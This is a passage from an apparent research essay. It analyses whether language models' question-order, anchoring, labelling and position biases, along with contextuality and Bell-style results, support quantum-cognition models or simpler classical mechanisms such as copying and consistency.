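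Consistency means that the second answer moves toward whatever fits the first. If a yes to one question fits a yes to the other, this looks just like copying. Now take two opposed questions, such as whether a city should build a bridge and whether it should leave the site alone. Here a copied yes is a contradiction, and the consistent answer is no. If the model gives the fitting answer 30% of the time and otherwise answers independently, both shares move by the same amount:

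effect on A = effect on B = 0.3 × (1 − 0.50 − 0.70) = −0.06

A general lean to "yes" produces an order effect only if its strength changes between the first question and the second. Suppose that 10% of the time, the model automatically answers yes to the second question, whatever it is. The share of yes answers rises from 50% to 55% when A is asked second, and from 70% to 73% when B is. This gives q = 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.50) = +0.02.

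A bias toward a letter or a printed position has the same effect when that option means "yes". When the researcher swaps the labels, the bias favors "no" and q becomes −0.02. Averaging over the two label mappings then hides both violations.

The table compares these mechanisms with a two-dimensional quantum model whose switching rate is 35%. Effects and q are in percentage points.

| Mechanism | Effect on A | Effect on B | q | Yes to no, A first | No to yes, A first |
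|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anchoring on a stated percentage** | +6 | −6 | – | – | – |
| **Copying** | +6 | −6 | 0 | 21% | 49% |
| **Consistency, opposed questions** | −6 | −6 | 0 | 51% | 79% |
| **Extra lean to "yes" on the second question** | +5 | +3 | +2 | 27% | 73% |
| **Pull to a letter that means "no"** | −5 | −7 | −2 | 37% | 63% |
| **Two-dimensional quantum model** | +6 | −20 | 0 | 35% | 35% |

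The two switching rates add up to 100% when the second answer does not depend on the first, as with a pure lean toward one answer. A lower sum means the first answer makes a matching second answer more likely, and a higher sum means it makes a matching answer less likely.

In Kang's Clinton–Gore pair, q changed sign when the answer letters were swapped, as we would expect if the model favored one letter. But in another historical pair, q was +0.96 with one assignment of letters to answers and +1.00 with the other, so the letters can't be the main cause there.

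### When do irrelevant numbers pull an answer?

In the classic anchoring experiment, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) put this and similar questions to six small, old open models. It measured the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, which reveals a shift even when the most likely answer stays the same. The average answer was usually higher after the higher number, but the size of the difference varied widely between models.

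Newer models differ even more. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked 50 factual questions, each in a fresh conversation. Before the question, the prompt gave a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low and was said to come from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index is the share of the gap between the two numbers that reappears in the answers, on a logarithmic scale. It was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b and about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B. At these values, gpt-oss-120b's answers are about 3% larger after the high number than after the low one, while Qwen3-8B's are more than twice as large.

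gpt-oss-120b resists anchors on some questions but not on others. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the same model and found an anchoring index of exactly zero on familiar facts but 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 for people. Bose points out that following the anchor may be rational when no other information is available. Jhang's low scores have a similar limitation, since an anchor should have little effect on a model that has already learned the answer. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash after screening for questions they could already answer.

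A model's confidence may affect anchoring more than its knowledge does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong but followed them when they were unsure, even if their answers were accurate. This complicates tests of the QQ equality, because anchoring is probably strongest on the questions where a model's answers vary.

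Numbers relevant to the task also have large effects on capable models. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted the errors in a passage after the prompt had suggested a count. A suggestion that was too low shifted GPT-5.4's results by 2.5 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 1.2. But a suggested count is a claim about the passage, so trusting it isn't necessarily a bias. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded work with and without information about an earlier score. Seven gave lower grades when they had this information, by up to 0.71 standard deviations, but the prompts differed in more than the score, so the effect of the score alone is unknown.

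An earlier answer about Clinton is more relevant to a question about Gore than a random number is, but less relevant than a claim about Gore. I would therefore not apply any of these effect sizes directly to question order, especially as anchoring results depend on the set-up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) builds 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, varying things like the model, the system prompt and how the prompt introduces the number, to illustrate how a researcher's choices can change the conclusion.

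### Copying, or sticking to its own answer?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and asked again. They left the first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the others. The replacement removed all trace of the model's first answer, whereas an experimenter can't completely erase a person's memory of having given one.

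The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 21 percentage points.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether blind copying was the reason. If it were, the model would have kept any answer shown as its own. They asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and presented the wrong answer as its own. It changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. In a separate experiment on latitudes, they left the answer visible but attributed it to another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time, about the same as the 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

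The experiment with another model is strong evidence against copying of the bare token, because the same token was in the prompt and had no detectable effect. The planted answers are weaker evidence. They rule out copying that ignores the question, but a model could still copy when it is unsure and correct the answer when the task is trivial. Sandhan and colleagues' experiment with a false history suggests this possibility, since the models they tested followed invented answers to personality questions, which have no obviously wrong option.

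Copying that depends on confidence would violate the QQ equality. Suppose a model says yes to A with probability 0.50 and to B with probability 0.95. It copies 40% of the time when the uncertain question A comes second, but only 10% of the time when B does. By Kang's formula for copying that depends on order,

q = (0.4 − 0.1) × (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.95) = +0.15

This is as large as the imbalance in the baseball poll, and it assumes only that firm answers are harder to move. If the explanation is right, q should grow with the difference in certainty between the two questions, which a researcher could check.

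Kumaran and colleagues tested only models that are now old, and they asked the same question twice instead of two related ones. Their result, which they call a choice-supportive bias, may therefore be narrower than an effect of one opinion on another.

### Words, letters and places on the page

A chatbot might answer no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" The cause may be a bias toward the word "no", toward that option's position in the prompt, or toward rejecting whatever it is asked about. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, with ten models in 23 configurations.

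Huang asked the model either whether it approved of a course of action or whether it opposed it, and listed either "yes" or "no" first. When "yes" came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning endorsed the same course 91 percentage points less often when endorsement required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". Huang's figures imply a gap of 49 points when "no" came first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is a pull toward the word "no", and half the difference between them, 21 points, is a pull toward the option listed last. A correction that assumed all models lean toward "yes" would therefore have increased the bias in this model's results.

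Further trials replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the question, the label mapping and the printed order independently. They showed a preference for the affirmative answer, whichever label it had. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, at −8 points, but had a bias of +42 points toward the affirmative answer with neutral labels. More reasoning reduced this bias to +22 points. Kang's letter swap could not have detected this preference, because it changes the letters but not which answer affirms the question. Detecting it would also require reversing the questions, for example by asking whether Clinton is dishonest.

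Huang also shows why a small bias can be misleading. In a simple model of the results, the probability of endorsing a course depends on

(stance ± m) / s

where the stance runs from −1 to +1, m is the pull of the wording and s sets how gradually the answers change from no to yes. A logistic curve turns this into a probability. If m is 0.2 and s is 0.1, reversing the wording moves a neutral stance from 12% to 88%, but a stance of 0.8 by only about 0.2 points. The pull is the same in both cases. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning barely reacted to the wording even though 17 of 18 dilemmas lay near its tipping point, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its tipping point, and its apparent lack of bias mostly reflected saturation. Finding no order effect therefore means little unless the model was close to undecided.

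The order of answer options also affects how models respond to ordinary survey questions. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They ran the original and 11 altered forms of each question 25 times per model, for 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models favoured the last option. Llama-3.1-8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was moved from first to last place. Kang cites a larger version of the study, with 18 models and 334,800 interviews, that found this recency bias in almost all the models.

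But the direction of the bias isn't fixed. In Huang's yes-or-no trials, both Gemini models favoured the option printed first, and this preference could reverse when the options had different labels. Both studies presented each question on its own, so they show that the biases exist but don't show that they differ between a first and a second question, as an order effect requires.

Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in free text and have another model classify it. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate set of graded ratings. Using this method in a QQ test would remove the letters and the printed options, but the earlier answer would still be in the conversation.

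### Experiments that would separate the accounts

One test is to replace the first answer with an irrelevant number. If the answer to B still shifts, the cause is anchoring rather than copying or consistency. The projective model has no rule for a random number to change a belief, so under that model B should have the same probability as when it is asked first.

**Attributing the first answer to another speaker** would test whether token copying explains the shift. If it does, the shift should remain. The shift should disappear if the model is staying consistent with its own answers, but also under the projective model, in which only the respondent's own answer changes the belief. The experiment can therefore rule out copying, but it can't distinguish the quantum account from consistency. The shift could also remain because the model treats the other speaker's view as evidence. In Jhang's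 experiments on new facts, introducing a fact with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned reduced the shift by only 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 setups. The prompt should not name the effect under study. Bose found that gpt-oss-120b never followed a group of scripted speakers who gave an obviously wrong answer, but followed them 83% of the time once the prompt identified the task as a famous conformity experiment.

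One test is to ask the first question but withhold its answer. For example, if B gets 70% on its own, 66% after an unanswered A and 64% on average after an answered A, then mentioning the topic accounts for four of the six points and the answer accounts for two. The projective model predicts 70% after an unanswered A, because an unanswered question should change nothing, or 64% if the language model answers A silently. It can accommodate 66% only if the language model answers silently on some occasions and not on others.

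**One test is to insert neutral filler between the questions.** *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a similar design for anchoring, with the anchor number at one of eight positions among background sentences. If copying causes the order effect and depends on how recent the first answer is, the filler should shrink the effect. In the projective model, neutral filler doesn't change the belief, so the effect should persist. A quantum modeller could let the belief drift during the filler, but this adds parameters, and the model no longer guarantees the QQ equality.

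Giving the two questions different label mappings would help distinguish copied letters from copied opinions. If A means yes on the first question and no on the second, only copying the letter reverses the answer. With the numbers used above, letter copying would raise the rate of disagreement from 35% to 65%. But q would still be zero, so testing the QQ equality alone would not reveal the difference.

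Suppose a researcher asks A, then B, then A again. With a switching rate of 35%, the two-dimensional quantum model predicts that the answer to A changes in 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 46% of conversations. A language model that can see its first answer will probably repeat it far more often than that predicts, as Gemma 3 did. The older memory model described by Busemeyer and colleagues can explain this repetition by adding a chance of copying. If the researcher hides the first answer, the language model can't copy it, so the 46% rate of change should reappear. Hiding the first answer is therefore the better test, and it is possible only with language models.

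| Outcome | Projective model | Generalised quantum models |
|---|---|---|
| **q is not zero** | Impossible | Possible |
| **Order matters, but A always gets the same answer again** | Impossible | Possible |
| **A first answer with probability 0.99 shifts B by far more than 10 points** | Impossible | Possible |
| **The order effect changes when labels swap** | Possible only if new labels make new questions | Possible |
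| **The order effect disappears when the answer is another speaker's** | Expected | Possible |

Like the 70 surveys, these experiments test only the projective model.

### Can copying be quantum-like?

A defender of the quantum account can accept all of these mechanisms and still object that quantum cognition describes behaviour, not the mechanisms that produce it. Even if researchers traced an order effect to the parts of a network that copy earlier tokens, much as *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces anchoring, the answers might still follow the projective rules. Valencia-Clavijo's results give some support for treating behaviour and mechanism separately, because a larger shift in the answers did not always go with a larger measured contribution from the anchor.

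The objection is fair, because a six-dimensional projective model can reproduce the results of symmetric copying exactly, so finding a copying mechanism wouldn't refute it. And if q stayed near zero across many pairs of questions with varied answers and clear order effects, that regularity would need an explanation, whatever the mechanism. But the one language model that Kang tested showed no such regularity.

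A quantum description is justified if it predicts results it was not fitted to better than a classical model with as many parameters. Symmetric copying is a suitable classical model to compare with the two-dimensional quantum model, because each needs three numbers per pair of questions. Two are the first-asked probabilities, and the third is a copying rate or an angle. For a new pair, the researcher can measure the two probabilities directly but has to get the third number from another source, such as ratings of how closely the questions are related. The researcher would use one set of pairs to learn how the ratings translate into a copying rate or an angle, fix both rules, and then predict the second answers for pairs that were not used to fit either rule.

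Suppose the rules give a new pair a copying rate of 0.3 or a quantum switching rate of 35%, and the probabilities of a yes when asked first are 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B, as before. Both models predict that the two answers disagree 35% of the time in either order, and that yes answers to A rise to 56% when it comes second. When B comes second, the copying model predicts 64% yes answers and the quantum model predicts 50%. Two hundred conversations would give a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the two predictions for B.

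Kumaran and colleagues applied this standard to a classical model. They fitted it to data from a factual quiz, tested it on held-out questions, and found that it also closely predicted confidence and changes of mind on mathematics problems. They did not compare it with a quantum model, so their study shows only that the method is practical. A quantum model with more dimensions could also predict 64% for B, but a fair comparison would then allow its classical rival as many extra parameters, such as separate copying rates for yes and no.

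## Do other quantum-style tests on language models show anything more?

Researchers have also tested language models for contextuality, violations of Bell's inequality and errors in combining probabilities. A short classical program could produce each of the results, and most of the experiments have little to do with question order. A positive result can still seem like stronger evidence of a quantum explanation than an order effect, because contextuality and Bell violations appear in quantum experiments and quantum cognition predicts some of the errors.

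### How much change do the order effects allow?

In everyday language, an answer is contextual if it depends on what came before, so every order effect counts. Wang, Solloway and colleagues use "context effects" in this sense. In *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) use a narrower meaning from physics. Under their theory, Contextuality-by-Default, answers are contextual only if some dependence on context remains after accounting for the ordinary shifts in each answer.

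The theory treats "Gore, asked first" and "Gore, asked second" as different variables, so two questions in two orders give four variables. A pollster sees only two of them at a time. Suppose we invent a script for each of 100 people, giving their answers in both orders. Together, the scripts must reproduce the answers the pollster found in each order. If the share of yes answers to question A is 12 points higher in one order, at least 12 people's scripts must give different answers to A in the two orders.

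The pair of questions is noncontextual if one set of scripts can keep the number of changes to this minimum for both questions at once, and contextual otherwise. In the noncontextual case, direct influence is enough to describe the data, because asking a question second just changes some of its answers.

For two yes-or-no questions there is a shortcut. Someone whose answers agree in one order and disagree in the other must have changed exactly one of them, so the disagreement rate can't change by more than the total number of changed answers. A noncontextual pair therefore has to satisfy

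|q| ≤ |marginal order effect on A| + |marginal order effect on B|

The vertical bars mean the size of a number, ignoring its sign. Kang derives this form from a theorem by Kujala and Dzhafarov. The theorem also implies that suitable scripts exist whenever the condition holds.

In the baseball poll, the order effects were −12.3 and −12.7 points, so the limit is 25.0 points. Because q was 15.1 points, below that limit, the poll isn't contextual, even though it violates the QQ equality.

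Dzhafarov and colleagues also give an invented example in which the size of q exceeds the limit. Each question gets a yes half the time, whether it comes first or second, but the two answers always agree when A comes first and always disagree when B comes first. The share of yes answers to each question doesn't change with the order, so the limit is zero, but q has a size of 100 points.

A classical program of a few lines could produce this by tossing a coin for the first answer, then repeating that answer if A came first and reversing it if B came first. So could a program that copies its first answer more often in one order than in the other. If both questions get 50% yes when asked first, and the program copies its first answer 40% of the time when A comes first but 20% when B does, q has a size of 10 points and neither question's share of yes answers changes with the order. The pair is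 therefore contextual by 10 points.

In physics, contextuality is surprising when there is good reason to think one measurement can't affect another. There is no such reason with a language model, which receives the whole conversation as input.

A group can also look contextual when none of its members are. Suppose half the people say yes to both questions when A comes first, but switch to no on A when B comes first. The other half say no to both when A comes first, but switch to yes on A when B comes first. Each person shows an ordinary order effect on A, but the two effects cancel in the average, which gives exactly the invented example above. The limit allows only for shifts that remain after averaging, so a contextual result from a mixture of people, personas or prompts may still come from direct influence alone.

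The limit can never be below zero, so q = 0 always means no contextuality. Satisfying the QQ equality and showing contextuality are therefore opposite outcomes. The projective quantum model requires q = 0, so it forbids contextuality in an experiment with two questions, and a researcher who found some would have evidence against that model. (The contextual systems that Dzhafarov and colleagues cite from quantum physics involve three or more measurements.)

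### People and one small language model

Dzhafarov and colleagues applied the condition to 73 pairs of questions from the data of Wang, Solloway and colleagues. In 67 pairs, the change in disagreement was below the limit. In five of the other six, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The last pair exceeded the limit by about 3 points, and its change in disagreement had a p-value of 0.008. But with 73 tests, there is about an even chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.01 by luck.

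They conclude that the human data show direct influence but no contextuality. They also found no contextuality in experiments on ambiguous figures, word combinations and visual matching, and propose that this may be true of behaviour in general. They don't take the absence of contextuality as evidence against quantum models, since the projective model correctly predicts it for question order.

Kang applied the same condition to Qwen3-4B and certified no pair as contextual. When Kang asked the questions directly, 16 of the 18 pairs were noncontextual and two were undecided. With the survey-respondent persona, five of eight pairs were noncontextual and three were undecided. So for most of the pairs that violated the QQ equality, the violation was no larger than their order effects allowed.

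The undecided pairs lay almost exactly on the limit. For the two job applicants, the order effects were 0 and 56 points, and q was also 56. The tiny probability that the model gave to other tokens was enough to leave the result undecided.

Saturation makes this outcome almost inevitable. If a model is completely certain, reversing the order changes neither answer, one answer or both. If neither changes, the size of q and the limit are both 0. If one changes, they are both 1. If both change, the size of q is 0 and the limit is 2. The size of q never exceeds the limit, so the model can't be contextual. A nearly certain model can exceed the limit only slightly, unless averaging over label mappings cancels its order effects. Kang's result is therefore weak evidence about models whose answers vary more.

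### Pronouns for a mechanic and a customer

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, report much more contextuality. They asked five open-weight models to fill the blank with "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". In some runs, an earlier sentence used a pronoun for the customer. That pronoun gives no information about the mechanic, but it often shifted the model's choice, usually toward the same gender.

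The experiment used 180 pairs of sentences, with each sentence serving as both the earlier and the later one. Kumar and colleagues classify 19% of the pairs as contextual for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, 27% for gpt-oss-20b, 39% for Gemma 3 12B and 52% for Phi-4. They interpret this as a dependence on context that simple repetition can't explain.

This test is the closest of these to a question-order experiment, because the sentences swap places and the first pronoun is in the context when the model chooses the second. But the experimenters wrote the first pronoun into the passage, so the model answered only one question. The test therefore shows more about how a pronoun in the text affects a later choice than about how a model's own answer affects one.

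The claim about repetition holds only if the model copies equally often in both orders. Uneven copying is enough to produce contextuality, as the example with rates of 40% and 20% shows. Copying could easily be uneven here, for instance if the customer's pronoun influences the choice of pronoun for the mechanic more than the other way around.

The calculation also has a problem. The formula in the appendix finds the link between the two pronouns by multiplying their separate probabilities, which treats the pronouns as independent. Under that assumption, the disagreement rate can never change by more than the two shares do, so no pair could count as contextual. The published percentages must therefore come from a different calculation, or from conditional probabilities that the formula doesn't show. A reader could check the percentages, because the experiment also tested each sentence on its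 own. Those results would supply the first-asked probabilities, and the runs with an earlier pronoun would supply the rest of the six numbers needed for q.

Sampling error is another possible explanation. Suppose a model answers both questions by independent coin tosses, so that q and both order effects are really zero. If they are estimated from a sample of whole conversations, the estimated q will still exceed the sum of the estimated order effects in about 22% of pairs. A larger sample doesn't lower this percentage, because all three errors shrink together. Kumar and colleagues count a pair if it is contextual with either printed order of the options, so each pair can qualify by chance in two ways, which would raise the figure to about 39%. Their estimates have a different error structure because the first pronoun was fixed, so one can't simply subtract these figures from theirs. But percentages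 in this range mean little without a margin for error. Counting every pair above the limit would make 8% of the human pairs contextual too.

The results also depended on the order of the two pronouns in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of pairs were contextual when the masculine option came first, compared with only 3% when the feminine option came first. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. If contextuality revealed how a model links the two people, the order of the options probably wouldn't matter so much.

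Saturation probably explains much of the difference from Kang's result. In the tests on gpt-oss-20b, the number of contextual pairs rose with the sampling temperature, as one would expect if the model's certainty had been hiding them. But the two studies also differ in task and sampling error, so comparing them can't separate the three explanations. Applying Kang's method to the pronoun sentences could, because token probabilities have no sampling error and would also show whether the answers are saturated.

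Kang also cites Thanh Luong Tuan's 2026 audit of business agents, which found no contextuality after correcting for direct influence. This is further evidence that the outcome depends on the task or method.

### An apple, a strawberry and a contradiction

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, found about 37 million contextual cases among 52 million. They used BERT, an older Google model that predicts a hidden word. In one of their examples, BERT receives three separate prompts, each of which starts with "There is an apple and a strawberry" and continues with one of these sentences:

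- The ___ is red and the same one is round.
- The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
- The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

No choice of fruit fits all three sentences. If the red one is round and the round one is sweet, then the sweet one must be red, which contradicts the third sentence. The researchers wrote in this contradiction to imitate a contextual quantum system. BERT supplies only the probability that the hidden word in each sentence is "apple" rather than "strawberry".

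With three such sentences, a case is contextual if the shifts in the answers to "Which is red?", "Which is round?" and "Which is sweet?" total less than 100 percentage points. Replacing BERT with a coin toss would give 50% for every answer and no shifts, so every case would be as contextual as possible.

BERT usually favored one answer strongly, and Lo and colleagues suggest that it often predicted the same noun in all three sentences with high probability. Suppose it gives "apple" 99% each time. The chance that the apple is the red one is 99% in the first sentence but 1% in the third, because there the red one is "the other one". That shift of 98 points is within the 100-point limit, so the case is barely contextual. If the probability in the second sentence is 95% instead, the other two questions shift by 4 points each. The total rises to 106, which is over the limit, so the case isn't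 contextual.

For a model this certain, whether a case is contextual depends on tiny doubts. It is contextual unless the doubt in the second sentence is at least as large as the other two doubts combined. If doubts varied at random over many orders of magnitude, the second would be that large about a third of the time, and the other two-thirds of cases would be contextual. The reported share was 71.1%, so random variation may be enough to explain it. However, the results did cluster sharply at the limit.

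Lo and colleagues also applied a stricter test from sheaf theory, which only 0.148% of cases passed. A case could pass only if BERT was almost undecided, giving each noun a probability between about 42% and 58% in all three sentences. Contextual cases were more common when the two nouns were similar in meaning, perhaps because BERT then has less basis for favoring one. These results don't concern question order, since BERT filled one blank per prompt and no answer came before another.

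### Which animal growls?

*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2025) adapted a test based on Bell's inequality, which physicists use to check whether two particles could have carried fixed values all along. ChatGPT and Gemini had to pick the best example of "The Animal Acts", such as "The Horse Whinnies". The animals were either a horse and a bear or a tiger and a cat, and the sounds were either growls and whinnies or snorts and meows. Combining each pair of animals with each pair of sounds gave four tests.

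Each answer scores +1 or −1, and a formula adds three of the four average scores and subtracts the fourth. If every choice had a fixed value regardless of how it was paired, the result would lie between −2 and 2. Quantum physics allows values up to about 2.83, and the formula's maximum possible value is 4.

In an earlier experiment, 81 people scored 2.42. With 81 repetitions per model, ChatGPT scored 2.25 under a prompt that encouraged imagination and 3.09 under a more neutral one. Gemini scored 2.12 and 4 under the same two prompts. When the researchers led the models through the tests in a conversation, both scored 4. Aerts and colleagues take these violations as evidence of quantum structure in the meaning of language, although four of the models' six scores are above the quantum maximum.

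The limit of 2 assumes that a choice isn't affected by what accompanies it. ChatGPT's answers to the first prompt show that this assumption is false here.

| Choice | Share in one pairing | Share in the other | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horse, not bear** | 54.3% with growls or whinnies | 66.7% with snorts or meows | 12.4 |
| **Tiger, not cat** | 61.7% with growls or whinnies | 14.8% with snorts or meows | 46.9 |
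| **Growls, not whinnies** | 48.2% with horse or bear | 100% with tiger or cat | 51.8 |
| **Snorts, not meows** | 95.1% with horse or bear | 18.5% with tiger or cat | 76.6 |

The shifts add up to 187.7 points, or about 3.75 on the scale from −1 to +1. Under Contextuality-by-Default, the value would therefore have to exceed 2 + 3.75 = 5.75 to show contextuality. No set of answers can exceed 4, so these answers show none by this measure. Dzhafarov and colleagues had raised the same objection to the human experiment and also found no contextuality in its data.

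A program that only looks up which sound each animal makes would score higher than ChatGPT did. If it always answers "The Horse Whinnies", "The Horse Snorts", "The Tiger Growls" and "The Cat Meows", it scores 4.

Aerts and colleagues reply that the ban on such influences belongs to physics, where it concerns signals between distant places, and that they are studying how words combine into a whole. They also argue that a violation proves that no single classical probability space can contain all four sets of answers. That is correct if "growls" has to be the same variable in every pairing, but the same is true of any order effect, and a classical model can give each pairing its own table. The test also doesn't concern question order, because the subject chooses once from four complete sentences, so neither half is answered first.

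### GPT-5 and the fallacies

The conjunction fallacy is rating "A and B" as more probable than at least one of the two events alone. In the best-known example, people read a description of Linda that fits a feminist, then judge "feminist and bank teller" more likely than "bank teller". The disjunction fallacy is rating "A or B" as less probable than at least one of the two events alone. Either fallacy is called single if the error holds for only one of the events and double if it holds for both.

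In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used the election questions from Huang and colleagues' study. They gave the August 2025 version of GPT-5 the age, sex, education and region of 553 participants, and compared its probabilities with the participants' own. People made several kinds of error, while GPT-5 made only single fallacies. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%.

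This pattern fits early quantum models of judgment, which assume that people consider the more probable event first. Suppose the "yes" axes for A and B are 45 degrees apart, and the belief arrow is 30 degrees from A's axis on the side away from B's. A then has probability 0.75 and B has probability 0.07. Projecting onto A and then onto B gives "A and B" a probability of 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375. This is higher than the probability of B alone, so the model produces a single fallacy. It can't produce a double fallacy, because the second projection can't lengthen the arrow, so "A and B" can never be more probable than A.

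Imannezhad and colleagues find that GPT-5 matches the early models better than it matches newer ones that add noise. The match is real but not very informative, because the early models allow fewer kinds of error. Any respondent who makes fewer kinds of error than people do will therefore tend to fit them better.

A classical program can show the same pattern. For "A and B", it outputs half the larger of the two probabilities, which is 0.375 in the example. For "not A", it outputs one minus the probability of A. For "A or B", it outputs one minus its answer for "neither A nor B", which is about 0.53, less than the 0.75 for A but more than the 0.07 for B. The program produces single fallacies of both kinds but never a double one.

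The study doesn't test question-order effects. In the early quantum model, the more probable event comes first regardless of the order in which the question lists the two, so question order doesn't affect the prediction. A test of order would ask GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about two states, such as Ohio and Michigan, with each state first in half of the conversations.
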